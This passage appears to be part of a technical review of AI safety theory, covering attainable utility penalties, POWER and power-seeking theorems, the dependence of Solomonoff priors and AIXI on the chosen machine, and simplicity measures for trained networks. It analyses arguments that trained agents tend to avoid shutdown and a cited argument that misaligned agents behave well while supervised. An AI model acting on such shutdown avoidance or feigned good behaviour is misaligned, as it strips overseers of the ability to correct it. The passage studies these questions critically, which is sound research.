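Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals. Each goal i is a reward function, which gives every state a number. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest expected total reward the agent could earn for goal i after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. With n auxiliary goals, Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, replaces the task reward R(s, a) with

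R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing, so this is a one-step inaction baseline. Gains in ability count as well as losses, so the agent also pays for escaping a shutdown.

The penalty depends heavily on the set of goals, even when the set favors no particular state. Suppose an agent can reach any of 100 states and stay there, delays hardly matter, and an action cuts off some of the states. One set of goals gives every state an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the best of n states has an average reward of n/(n + 1). Another set has one goal per state, "be in state x", as in relative reachability.

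| States left | Average loss with random rewards | Average loss with one goal per state |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

With random rewards, losing half the states adds almost no penalty, because a nearly ideal state usually remains. The penalty becomes large only when almost every option disappears, as in a shutdown. Changing λ can't make the two columns match, because going from 50 states to 10 multiplies the loss by eight in one column and by less than two in the other.

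### Auxiliary goals in the experiments

Turner first tested AUP in five small gridworlds, much like those used to test relative reachability. The auxiliary goals were 30 reward functions drawn uniformly at random. A planning agent with the AUP penalty passed all five tests, and a separate test that varied the number of goals found that five goals were enough. Variants that used a different baseline or penalized only losses each failed at least one test. Turner argues that relative reachability would also have passed all five if it had used the one-step baseline and penalized gains. The choice of goals therefore probably mattered less than the other choices in these worlds, but each world had only dozens of states and one possible side effect.

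SafeLife, the set of larger worlds from the previous section, has billions of states, and an agent can't learn to pursue a goal that assigns an unrelated random number to every view of such a world. Turner therefore used a single auxiliary goal. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network called an autoencoder learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. For comparison, Turner tried a random projection, which turns a simplified view of the world into a number without learning. The table gives side effects as a share of those caused by an agent trained with the same algorithm but no penalty.

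| Task | Autoencoder | Random projection |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few others to protect | 28% | Worse |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About 100% |
| Build patterns, more others to protect | 63% | Slightly worse |
| Build patterns near random spawners | 39% | 52% |

The autoencoder did better on every task. Its reward depends on what varied while the agent explored, so it is less arbitrary than it may seem. The last figure for the random projection is doubtful because Turner also describes the projection's performance on that task as extremely poor.

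Side effects usually increased when the autoencoder produced 4, 16 or 64 numbers and the auxiliary reward was a random weighted sum of them, apparently because these more complex rewards are harder to learn. In the gridworlds, using more auxiliary goals had reduced side effects, but the SafeLife results with four and eight goals surprised Turner, who could not explain them.

Turner attributes the success of a single goal to the strong correlation of achievable values across goals, which means that destroying things makes most goals harder to achieve. If so, the choice of distribution matters little for broad destruction but much more for harm that affects few goals. An action that ruins one goal in a hundred and leaves the rest unaffected has an average effect of 1%, even if that goal is the one people care about. SafeLife's score counts only damage to one colour of pattern, so it provides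 little evidence about such cases.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use a distribution over goals to define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s, a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution D over reward functions,

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where R is drawn from D and V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can earn for R from s onwards. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. In a dead end with reward r, the formula gives r.

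Suppose an agent can go left or right. Going left leads to one final outcome, A, such as shutdown. Going right lets the agent choose between two final outcomes, B and C. If the three rewards are independent and identically distributed, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so going right is optimal with probability 2/3. If A is instead the best outcome under 90% of goals, going right is optimal with probability 1/10.

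| Distribution over goals | Right is optimal | POWER after left | POWER after right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rewards, uniform from 0 to 1 | 67% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| One outcome worth 1, the others 0, all equally likely | 67% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| The same, but 90% of goals value A | 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

POWER also depends on the scale of each goal's rewards. If 60% of goals value only A, at 1, and 40% value only B, at 10, then most goals favour left, but POWER is 0.6 after left and 4 after right. Multiplying all of one goal's rewards by 10 doesn't change the best behaviour for that goal, but it gives the goal 10 times as much weight in the average. Anyone using POWER therefore has to choose a common scale as well as a distribution. The same applies to AUP. In the gridworlds, Turner divided the penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals.

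### Results that hold for most permutations

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the distribution. They address this by proving results about every distribution together with all its permutations, the versions that swap which outcomes get which rewards.

A goal that values A at 10, B at 5 and C at 0 is one of six ways to assign these numbers to the outcomes. A gets the 10 in two of them and B or C in the other four, so two-thirds of the permutations favour going right. The same argument works for distributions. If a distribution favours left, swapping A with B produces one that favours right. Different distributions remain different after the swap, so at least as many distributions favour right as favour left.

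The general theorem applies when the options at one state contain a copy of those at another after relabelling states. The state with more options then has at least as much POWER for at least half of the permutations of any bounded distribution. Under similar conditions, an action that keeps more options open is at least as likely to be optimal for at least half of the permutations of any distribution, bounded or not. When an agent cares only about its long-run average reward, this implies that most permutations favour avoiding permanent shutdown.

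Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, strengthen the result. If the larger set of outcomes contains n separate copies of the smaller one, at least n times as many permutations favour the larger set as favour the smaller. With 500 copies, at least 500 out of 501 permutations favour the larger set or are neutral. They also show that the agent doesn't have to be good at pursuing its goal, since the result holds for agents that accept any outcome above a threshold, and even for agents that always choose the worst one. The result therefore depends mostly on the number of outcomes, and applies to any method that chooses by expected utility alone.

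### Counting permutations is a choice of measure

This is consistent with the 10% in the example. The distribution in which 90% of goals value A has three distinct permutations, which put the 90% on A, B or C. Going right is optimal with probability 10%, 95% and 95% respectively. The theorem holds because going right is probably optimal under two of the three, but the agent's goal may well come from the first.

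Counting the permutations gives each one the same weight. The probabilities that going right is optimal, 10%, 95% and 95%, then average to 2/3, exactly the result for independent, identically distributed rewards, so counting amounts to assuming a symmetric distribution. With weights of 90% on the first permutation and 5% on each of the other two, the probability is only 18.5%.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "most" uses the counting measure and that designers may be more likely to specify some permutations than others. They add that designers usually try to specify a good reward, though they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

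The count also depends on how one divides the world into outcomes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If four such states replace A, they make up four of the six final outcomes, and going right is optimal with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3. With enough such states, the theorem implies that most permutations favour entering Dreamland.

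One could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply, but points out that it gives up the counting argument. The reply relies on knowing which outcomes the agent would treat as equivalent, which is information about the agent's goals.

### Quantilizers and the base distribution

For a quantilizer, which samples from the best fraction q of a trusted distribution, the result also requires an assumption about that distribution. Turner and Tadepalli prove it when the trusted distribution is uniform over the available outcomes. The table shows the probability that a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses A, first when the trusted distribution is uniform and then when it gives A 80% and each of the others 10%.

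| Rank of A under the goal | Uniform base | Base with 80% on A |
|---|---|---|
| First | 67% | 100% |
| Second | 33% | 80% |
| Last | 0% | 60% |

Two-thirds of permutations make B or C more likely than A with the uniform base, but with the other base A is more likely whatever the goal.

Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the result extends to any base that gives every outcome in the larger set at least as much probability as every outcome in the smaller one. They do not prove the general case, but the case of three outcomes is easy to check. A quantilizer fills its quota from the highest-ranked outcome down, so if B or C ranks first, that outcome gets at least as much probability as A. A can therefore get more probability than B and C combined only when A ranks first, which happens in a third of the permutations.

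Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't cover a trusted distribution in which shutting down is common. A designer may therefore be able to make a quantilizer accept shutdown by using such a distribution as its base distribution, without knowing much about the goal.

### Whether trained goals resemble random ones

Thorstad's main objection is that permutations of a goal have no influence on an agent that has the original goal. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could in principle have had these values reversed. Adding blackmail and murder to the bad options greatly increases the number of permutations that favour crime, but hardly makes this person more likely to be a criminal. The permutations would matter if a slightly different upbringing (or, for an AI, slightly different training) could easily have produced them. The theorems can't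 show this because they contain no model of training.

This objection seems correct as a reading of the theorems, but it doesn't show that training produces good goals. To argue that it does, Thorstad relies partly on language models' understanding of morality. When told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, rejected the idea of giving everyone tumours to speed up research. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent. Turner also points out in his thesis that an AI could know what people want and still pursue something else.

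Thorstad also argues that POWER is too broad to support predictions of catastrophe. An agent that wants to help people or save whales has reason to improve its ability to do so, which needn't involve taking control from anyone. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad discusses, agrees that agents may tend to keep options open but denies that this means disempowering people. For example, removing people could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

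Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár reply most directly to the objection about training in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that an agent learns some goal and consider only "training-compatible" goals, those consistent with its training. The agent then faces a new choice between shutting down and continuing. They show that a goal can be changed to favour continuing without affecting any reward received in training. If the agent's goal is drawn uniformly from the training-compatible set, the agent is therefore likely to avoid shutdown.

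In the example above, if training never involved A, B or C, the training data can't distinguish goals that differ only in how they rank those outcomes. Permuting the outcomes is then legitimate, and the answer is again 2/3. But if training rewarded the agent for accepting shutdown, and its goal treats the new shutdown like the old ones, permuting the outcomes would change the training rewards, so the argument no longer applies.

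This is a clear improvement on counting all possible goals, but it still assumes a uniform draw. Two goals can fit the training data equally well while one is much easier for a neural network to learn. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, makes the related criticism that the argument replaces the assumption of optimal behaviour with one about training compatibility but still needs an idealisation.

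Turner and Tadepalli have another reply, based on the training process instead of the goal. They call a process retargetable if changing its settings, such as the rewards, can redirect the resulting agent from one kind of outcome to another. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, DQN, an older learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so no choice of rewards can lead it to the rooms beyond. Algorithms that explore better can learn to go wherever the reward is. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable methods to be more retargetable, so that most settings would eventually produce agents that seek power. This argument doesn't assume that an agent's goal is its training reward, an assumption Turner rejects. But "most settings" is again a count, and developers don't choose settings at random.

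Training might also favour power-seeking more than a uniform distribution over goals would. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an agent with broad, misaligned goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise misbehaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high rewards, so training would reinforce the goals behind it. The argument applies only if such goals have already developed, and it includes no estimate of how often that happens.

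### What distributions that express ignorance can predict

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the claim that power is useful for most goals. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by distributions that are symmetric, meaning that permuting the outcomes leaves them unchanged, and regular, meaning that they rule out no range of goals in advance. His agents maximise expected utility over final outcomes, so his results don't depend on discounted rewards at each step. He finds that several versions of power are useful for most goals under these distributions, but proves that no such measure of power can rank every pair of options.

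Two symmetric distributions over goals can give different answers about which option is better for most goals. Suppose there are five final outcomes, A to E. The safe option lets the agent choose A or B. The gamble has a 10% chance of letting it choose any of the five and otherwise produces E. If each goal assigns a value of 1 to one outcome and almost 0 to the rest, the gamble is better for 60% of goals, those that value C, D or E. If each outcome's reward is instead drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the safe option is better for about 65% of goals. Symmetry therefore does not determine the distribution, and a claim about "most goals" can depend on whether goals are narrow or broad.

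This disagreement disappears when one option offers complete control. An option that lets the agent bring about any outcome, at no cost, is at least as good as every other option for every goal, so no distribution over goals ranks it below another. Tarsney therefore concludes that power is a better guide to behaviour when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. He also says it is unclear how hard it will be to train unwanted tendencies out of an agent, and he doesn't defend the whole argument for catastrophic risk.

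*The Veto Variable* expresses more confidence in the existing results. It describes power-seeking as proved for optimal policies under symmetric reward distributions and for learned goals under assumptions about training, and as measured in small simulated worlds. But it leaves open whether frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable, and more theorems about permutations can't answer that question. A better way to obtain the distribution would be to train many agents in realistic ways, with different rewards and starting points, and count how many avoid shutdown in situations their training did not cover.

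## Choosing the language of a simplicity prior

The symmetric distributions in the previous section express ignorance by treating all outcomes alike. A simplicity prior instead favours hypotheses with shorter descriptions, and it can cover every hypothesis that a computer can represent. But anyone who uses one has to choose the language of the descriptions.

### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's prior

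The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, relative to a universal machine U, is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x:

K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

where |p| is the number of bits in the program p. Andrei Kolmogorov published this definition in 1965. A year earlier, Ray Solomonoff had used the same idea to construct a prior for predicting sequences:

M_U(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

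The sum is over all programs that make U's output begin with x, excluding any that extend a shorter such program. Equivalently, M_U(x) is the probability that U's output begins with x if coin tosses determine its program. Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that a string can therefore have a high weight because of one short program or many longer ones.

The probability that the next bit after x is 1 is M_U(x1) / M_U(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1 unless one rescales them.

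The simplicity prior from the first section gives a hypothesis h a weight proportional to 2^(−K_U(h)), where K_U(h) is the length in bits of its shortest program. A hypothesis whose shortest program has 20 bits therefore gets 1,024 times the weight of one whose shortest program has 30 bits.

### The invariance theorem

A universal machine U can imitate any other machine V with the help of a translator, a string t such that U, given t followed by p, does whatever V does with p. If p is the shortest program for x on V, then t followed by p prints x on U, so

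K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |t|

If V is universal too, a translator in the other direction gives the reverse inequality. The two complexities of any x therefore differ by at most the length of the longer translator, a result called the invariance theorem.

Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, which is negligible when measuring the complexity of a text as long as *War and Peace*. The difference matters much more in a prior, where the weight of a hypothesis falls exponentially with the length of its description. With a 100-bit translator, switching languages can change the weight of one hypothesis by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and it may then take 100 bits of evidence to offset the change. That means 100 observations if the right hypothesis predicts each one with certainty and the wrong one gives each a probability of 1/2, or about 660 if the wrong one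 gives each a probability of 0.9. Switching languages can also raise the weight of one hypothesis while lowering that of its rival. With 100-bit translators in both directions, the odds between them can change by a factor of up to 2²⁰⁰.

*All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) collects several opinions on the length of translators between natural programming languages. Leonid Levin, an early contributor to the theory, hoped for tens of bits. Bauwens and his co-authors base a rough estimate on 8-bit computers, on which an interpreter for a fairly complex language such as Pascal could fit into a few kilobytes.

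| Opinion | Translator length | Example | Possible change in prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levin's hope | Tens of bits | 50 bits | 10¹⁵ |
| Kolmogorov's guess | Hundreds of bits | 500 bits | 10¹⁵⁰ |
| Estimate from old interpreters | 10,000 to 100,000 bits | 10,000 bits | 10³⁰¹⁰ |

They also give an application in which such differences would undermine the conclusion. Suppose 1,000 tosses of a supposedly fair coin all come up heads. Every sequence of 1,000 tosses is equally improbable if the coin is fair, so this one must be suspicious because it is simple. If it has a 100-bit description, about 2¹⁰⁰ sequences are at least as simple, and the probability of getting one of them from a fair coin is about 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁹⁰⁰, which is overwhelming evidence against the coin. In a language where the same description takes 1,000 bits, the probability is about 1, so the result is no evidence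 against the coin.

The theory doesn't limit the length of a translator. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes a string of a million random bits, which an ordinary machine gives a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. He then defines a machine that prints this string when its program is "0" and, when a program starts with 1, passes the rest to the ordinary machine. The new machine is universal, and it gives the string a weight of more than 1/2. It needs only a one-bit translator to imitate the ordinary machine, but the ordinary machine needs a translator of about a million bits to imitate it.

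### A machine that expects ones after zeros

Even a modest change of machine can reverse a prediction. After ten zeros, most people would expect another zero. In an ordinary programming language, the program "print 0 forever" is shorter than "print ten zeros, then print 1 forever", so Solomonoff's prior also seems to make another zero more likely.

Let G be a machine that runs programs as U does but flips every bit of output after the tenth. The program that prints only zeros on U prints ten zeros and then ones on G, and the program that prints ten zeros and then ones on U prints only zeros on G, so the two sequences swap complexities. If the prior based on U gives a zero probability 0.95 after ten zeros, the prior based on G gives a one probability 0.95.

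G is universal, and someone used to G would see U as the machine with the odd rule, since relative to G, U flips every bit after the tenth. Neth relates such cases to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called an object "grue" if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. All emeralds seen so far are both green and grue, and "green" is simpler than "grue" only in a language that already contains the word "green".

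The ten zeros don't favor either continuation, because both fit them perfectly. The eleventh bit shows which one is right, but another machine could start flipping bits only after the eleventh, or after the millionth. For any finite set of data, some universal machine therefore assigns high probability to the pattern breaking immediately afterwards.

### Why predictions recover

Once the machine is fixed, a predictor that always bets on the more probable next bit makes at most |p| mistakes on a sequence generated by a program p, however long the sequence is. Whenever the predictor is wrong, the programs that predicted the true bit had at most half of the remaining weight, so at least half of the weight is lost. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can never fall below 2^(−|p|), because p always keeps that weight.

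On another machine, the shortest program for the same sequence is longer by at most the length of a translator. Each bit of the translator adds at most one mistake to the bound, so a 10,000-bit translator adds at most 10,000. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the translator can be too long for any finite-time guarantee to hold for all machines, but that prediction succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of machine.

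The bound limits how many mistakes the predictor makes, but not when they happen or how serious they are. That is acceptable for a forecaster that learns the right answer after each forecast, but an agent that acts on its forecasts may never learn what the actions it rejected would have led to.

### Why actions need not recover

The standard model of such an agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It weights all computable environments by a simplicity prior, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that some universal machines make AIXI behave absurdly forever.

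Their main example is the "dogmatic" prior. Choose any policy π that a computer can carry out, however pointless. Then define an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π, and gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. A suitable universal machine gives this punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and multiplies the original weights of all environments by ε/2, where ε is a small number. (The weights may add up to less than 1.)

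With ε = 0.01, the agent assigns a probability of about 99% to the punishing environment. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent expects an average reward of 0.02 from following π. In the agent's view, any other action has about a 99% chance of leading to zero reward, so even if it otherwise led to the maximum reward, its expected value would be below 0.01. The agent therefore follows π, and would deviate only if its expected reward under π fell to about 0.01 or less.

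Experience doesn't correct this belief, because the punishing environment and the original mixture fit the evidence equally well as long as the agent follows π, like the pairs of hypotheses that Cohen and colleagues constructed for their imitator. The agent can learn to predict everything it sees, including its own poor rewards, without ever finding out that another policy would have been better.

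In a task where the agent earns a point for each bit it guesses correctly, a dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. If the agent cares only about the next reward, the threat of punishment no longer deters it, and AIXI then predicts well.

Another example, the "indifference" prior, applies to an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Each program begins with m extra bits, which the machine uses to scramble the agent's m actions. Since the prior treats all scramblings as equally likely, every action has the same expected result, so any behaviour is optimal.

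Leike and Hutter extend the problem to Bayesian agents in general, provided that the agent's hypotheses include environments that react to its actions and that the hypotheses can be reweighted freely. One exception is an agent that plans further and further ahead and considers only environments in which it can always return to any earlier state. No mistake is permanent in these environments, so the agent can't come to expect a permanent punishment.

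The results show that no invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine affects AIXI's behaviour, as one does for predictions. They don't show that an ordinary programming language would produce a dogmatic agent, because these machines were designed to produce bad behaviour.

### Intelligence scores

The measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which Hibbard criticised for bias, has the same dependence. It scores a policy π by

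Υ_U(π) = Σ 2^(−K_U(ν)) · V(π, ν)

where the sum runs over computable environments ν, and V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of π in ν, on a scale from 0 to 1. By this formula, the most intelligent agent is AIXI with the same machine U.

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI with a different machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They take a policy that scores terribly under U and give AIXI the dogmatic prior that makes it follow that policy. Changing the machine that defines the test, while keeping the agent fixed, can also give AIXI a low score. In some environment, AIXI's preferred first action leads to zero reward forever and every other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. If the test's machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Every computable policy, including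 "do nothing", gets nearly the highest possible intelligence score under some machine.

An intelligence score of this kind therefore means little unless the reference machine is stated. Leike and Hutter go further and call the measure "entirely subjective". Their theorems don't show whether two ordinary languages would rank actual agents differently, which is a more useful question for anyone applying the measure.

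Pareto optimality compares policies without weighting environments. It requires that no other policy do at least as well in every environment and better in some. Every policy meets this condition, including AIXI with any choice of machine, so it can't be used to choose between policies. If a second policy does better than the first in some environment, there is always another computable environment that leads both to a point where they act differently, then gives the first high reward and the second low reward.

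### Whether enough data settles the matter

The usual reply to worries about the choice of machine is that different Solomonoff priors converge. By the invariance theorem, each of any two Solomonoff priors gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the weight that the other gives it. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that, as the data grow, the largest disagreement between the two rescaled priors about the probability of any future event almost surely tends to zero.

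"Almost surely" allows exceptions with a total prior probability of zero, and Neth notes that there are sequences on which two Solomonoff priors never agree. Convergence can also be extremely slow. Leike shows that, for a computable sequence, the probability the prior assigns to a wrong next symbol falls to zero more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero. The theorem also covers only beliefs about data that will arrive, so it does not apply to the dogmatic agent's mistaken beliefs, which concern actions the agent never takes.

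Neth's own objection is that nobody can use these priors. No algorithm can compute Solomonoff's prior, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every string. Its defenders reply that one can approximate it, for example by searching for short programs for a limited time. But such approximations are not guaranteed to converge.

The argument relies on a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which takes any computable prior and builds a sequence one bit at a time, always choosing the bit that the prior considers less likely (or either bit if they are equally likely). The sequence is computable because the prior is. Yet the prior never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2, so it gives the whole infinite sequence probability zero. Every computable prior thus rules out some computable sequence, and two priors can rule out different ones.

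For example, one prior might treat every bit as the toss of a fair coin. Another might give a probability of 1/2 to the fair coin and 1/2 to a sequence of only zeros. After 20 zeros, the first prior still gives another zero a probability of 0.5, while the second gives it a probability above 0.999999. If the zeros continue, the two priors' predictions will never agree. When one prior gives positive probability to an event that another gives probability zero, the first must also give positive probability to the two ending up in complete disagreement.

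Neth concludes that defenders can't appeal to both convergence and approximation. They could restore convergence by requiring all acceptable approximations to rule out the same things, but Neth objects that this gives up the aim of learning every computable pattern. That seems a reasonable sacrifice in practice, since a system with limited computing power can't learn every such pattern anyway. One computable alternative is the speed prior, which penalizes programs for their running time as well as their length. Leike describes a version whose average rate of excess errors tends to zero on any source whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time. Someone still has to decide which patterns to leave out. The coin-and-zeros example is far cruder than any serious attempt to approximate Solomonoff's prior, so the dilemma shows that convergence isn't guaranteed, but not how often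 approximations would disagree in practice.

### Demanding a short translator

Another reply is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some reference machine. This restriction excludes Müller's machine, which favours a particular million-bit string, but it is less effective against the machines that mislead AIXI, as the following upper bounds from Leike's thesis show. The middle column omits a fixed overhead and a description of the ordinary machine.

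| Prior | To run the bad machine on the ordinary one | To run the ordinary machine on the bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic | Descriptions of π and ε | −log₂ ε bits, rounded up |
| Indifference | Description of m | m bits |
| Gödel | Description of the rules of arithmetic | 0 bits |

With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 bits to imitate the ordinary one. If π is "do nothing", the translator in the other direction can also be short. The requirement does exclude the indifference prior for an agent that looks a million steps ahead, because the translator in the last column may need a million bits.

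The "Gödel" prior affects AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that considers only policies with a proof, within arithmetic, that they don't exaggerate the reward they will earn. The prior's reference machine behaves like the ordinary machine, except that it also searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and would give a false answer if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the two machines always give the same outputs, so no limit on translator length excludes the Gödel machine. But by Gödel's theorem, arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so AIXItl can't verify any policy. For an agent that reasons about its own prior, even the way a programmer writes the machine down can therefore matter.

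The requirement also gives no reason to choose U as the reference machine, and a machine close to U may be far from G. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the requirement "just pushes the choice" to the reference machine.

### The search for a natural machine

Müller tried to weight universal machines by how easily other machines imitate them. He reasoned that unnatural machines, such as one that stores a million random bits, should be hard to imitate. Suppose we feed a universal machine a single random bit and treat the machine in its resulting state as a new machine. At least one of the two possible results is also universal. Repeating the step gives a random walk among universal machines. If each machine had a stable long-run frequency in this walk, that frequency would be a natural weight for the machine, and averaging over machines with these weights would give a prior that favours none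 of them arbitrarily.

No such frequencies exist. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal machines in which the walk moves from the i-th machine to the next with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁱ, and otherwise returns to an ordinary machine. The probability of never leaving the chain is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 0.29, so the walk can continue along it forever instead of settling into stable frequencies. He compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine in it mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself.

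The method does work for some restricted sets of machines. In one set, a special string in the input resets every machine to the same universal machine, but someone has to choose that string and machine.

Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. Renaming all outputs by a fixed computable rule does not change how the machines imitate one another. Flipping every bit after the tenth is such a rule, and it turns U into G, so any method that uses only how machines imitate each other must treat U and G alike. Müller believes that every attempt to remove the dependence will fail for this reason. The argument is convincing for methods that use only imitation. A method that also used what the strings describe could distinguish U from G, but descriptions of the world have the same problem. For example, listing the velocities of the particles in a box of gas before their positions, instead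 of after, could change the complexity of the same state.

Bauwens and colleagues ask whether a stricter definition of a universal machine would leave fewer candidates. For ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, the stricter definition allows exactly the same complexity functions. Kolmogorov required only that a machine's complexities exceed those of any other machine by no more than a constant. Solomonoff's stricter definition requires a translator for every other machine. The proof starts from a machine that meets only Kolmogorov's requirement. A program that begins with a very long run of zeros is never the shortest one for its output, because one could state the number of zeros more briefly. One can therefore reassign all such programs to imitating other machines without changing any complexity. The allowed functions still differ in peculiar ways. For example, every string has an even complexity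 on some universal machines and an odd one on others.

Agreeing on one language would also solve the problem, and researchers have proposed several. Levin described one in 1977, and Gregory Chaitin later used a version of the programming language LISP. As far as Bauwens and colleagues know, nobody else has made significant use of either. John Tromp's language, based on combinatory logic, has a universal program of only 425 bits, but his constant for a basic theorem about the complexity of pairs is 1,876 bits.

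Bauwens and colleagues show how to get much smaller constants by designing the machine to suit the proof. They add a 10-bit command for each operation the proof needs, and can add a hundred such commands while making other programs only 10 bits longer. This is useful in mathematics, where the final result often doesn't mention the machine. In a prior, it would let someone build in their preferences, since a 10-bit command can just as easily stand for a favourite hypothesis.

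### Learning the language from data

Bauwens and colleagues also suggest, half seriously, that a large language model could supply the probabilities, though people would have to agree on the model and its training data. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) develops a theoretical counterpart to this idea. Young's method starts with a "hyperprior" that gives every universal machine some weight. Given a dataset of separate sequences, it multiplies each machine's weight by the probability that the machine's Solomonoff prior assigned to the dataset. Machines that predicted the dataset well then have more influence on the prediction of the next sequence.

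If the hyperprior gives weight w to a machine whose prior matches the true source, the total loss on the dataset is less than −log₂ w bits higher than it would be if the source were known. With w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and 1,000 sequences, the extra loss averages less than 0.1 bits per sequence.

Young also proves that every such mixture of machines is the Solomonoff prior of a single universal machine, and that every Solomonoff prior is such a mixture. Choosing a hyperprior is therefore another way of choosing a machine, and Young accepts that the method depends on the hyperprior just as Solomonoff's depends on the machine. The advantage is that a dataset can correct a poor choice, provided the data bear on the point in dispute. In the dogmatic case, the data may all come from agents that followed π. A dogmatic machine then predicts them as well as an ordinary one, so updating the hyperprior favours neither.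 Records of agents that deviated from π and came to no harm could help.

### Exploring despite the prior

An agent could also gather such records itself. In Thompson sampling, it draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. Even a dogmatic agent would then sometimes draw an environment without the punishment and depart from π. Leike proves that, whatever positive weights the prior gives to the environments the agent considers, this method eventually performs about as well in any of them as is possible from the agent's situation at that time.

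The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an agent stuck in an inescapable trap also meets it when all its remaining actions are equally bad. To be sure of finding the best policy, the agent must also try actions it considers likely to be disastrous, in case they lead to something valuable. Leike shows that the agent's average loss per step tends to zero if it can always recover from its mistakes and the way it discounts later rewards meets some conditions.

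If mistakes can be permanent, the agent needs a safer source of information. The cautious imitator described earlier asks a person for help, but its behavior also depends on the choice of language. Its threshold α depends on the initial weight of the true hypothesis about that person. If a different language makes that hypothesis's description 100 bits longer, the required α can fall by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, which can lead the imitator to ask more questions.

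## Choosing what to count in simplicity arguments about trained networks

A neural network favours some of the hypotheses that fit its training data over others. Unlike a simplicity prior, which its user has to write down, this preference is a by-product of the network's design and training. Arguments about which goals an AI will learn often rely on an assumption about this preference, that one kind of goal is simpler or more numerous than another. Both claims need a measure. One can count functions (what the network outputs for every input), parameter settings, training runs from random starting points, or programs weighted by length.

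### Exclusive-or under different measures

A Boolean function of two inputs outputs 0 or 1 for each of the four possible input pairs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such functions. Exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, has weight 1/16 if all functions count equally.

Now suppose the function comes from the simplest neural network, a single threshold unit. It outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0 and 0 otherwise, and we draw w₁, w₂ and b at random. Exclusive-or then has probability zero. To output 0 for (0, 0), the unit needs b ≤ 0. To output 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), it needs w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and since b isn't positive, w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 as well. The unit therefore outputs 1 for (1, 1), where exclusive-or is 0.

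Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, prove a general result for units with n inputs, b = 0 and weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of input combinations for which such a unit outputs 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. For two independent weights drawn from the same distribution, the probabilities are as follows.

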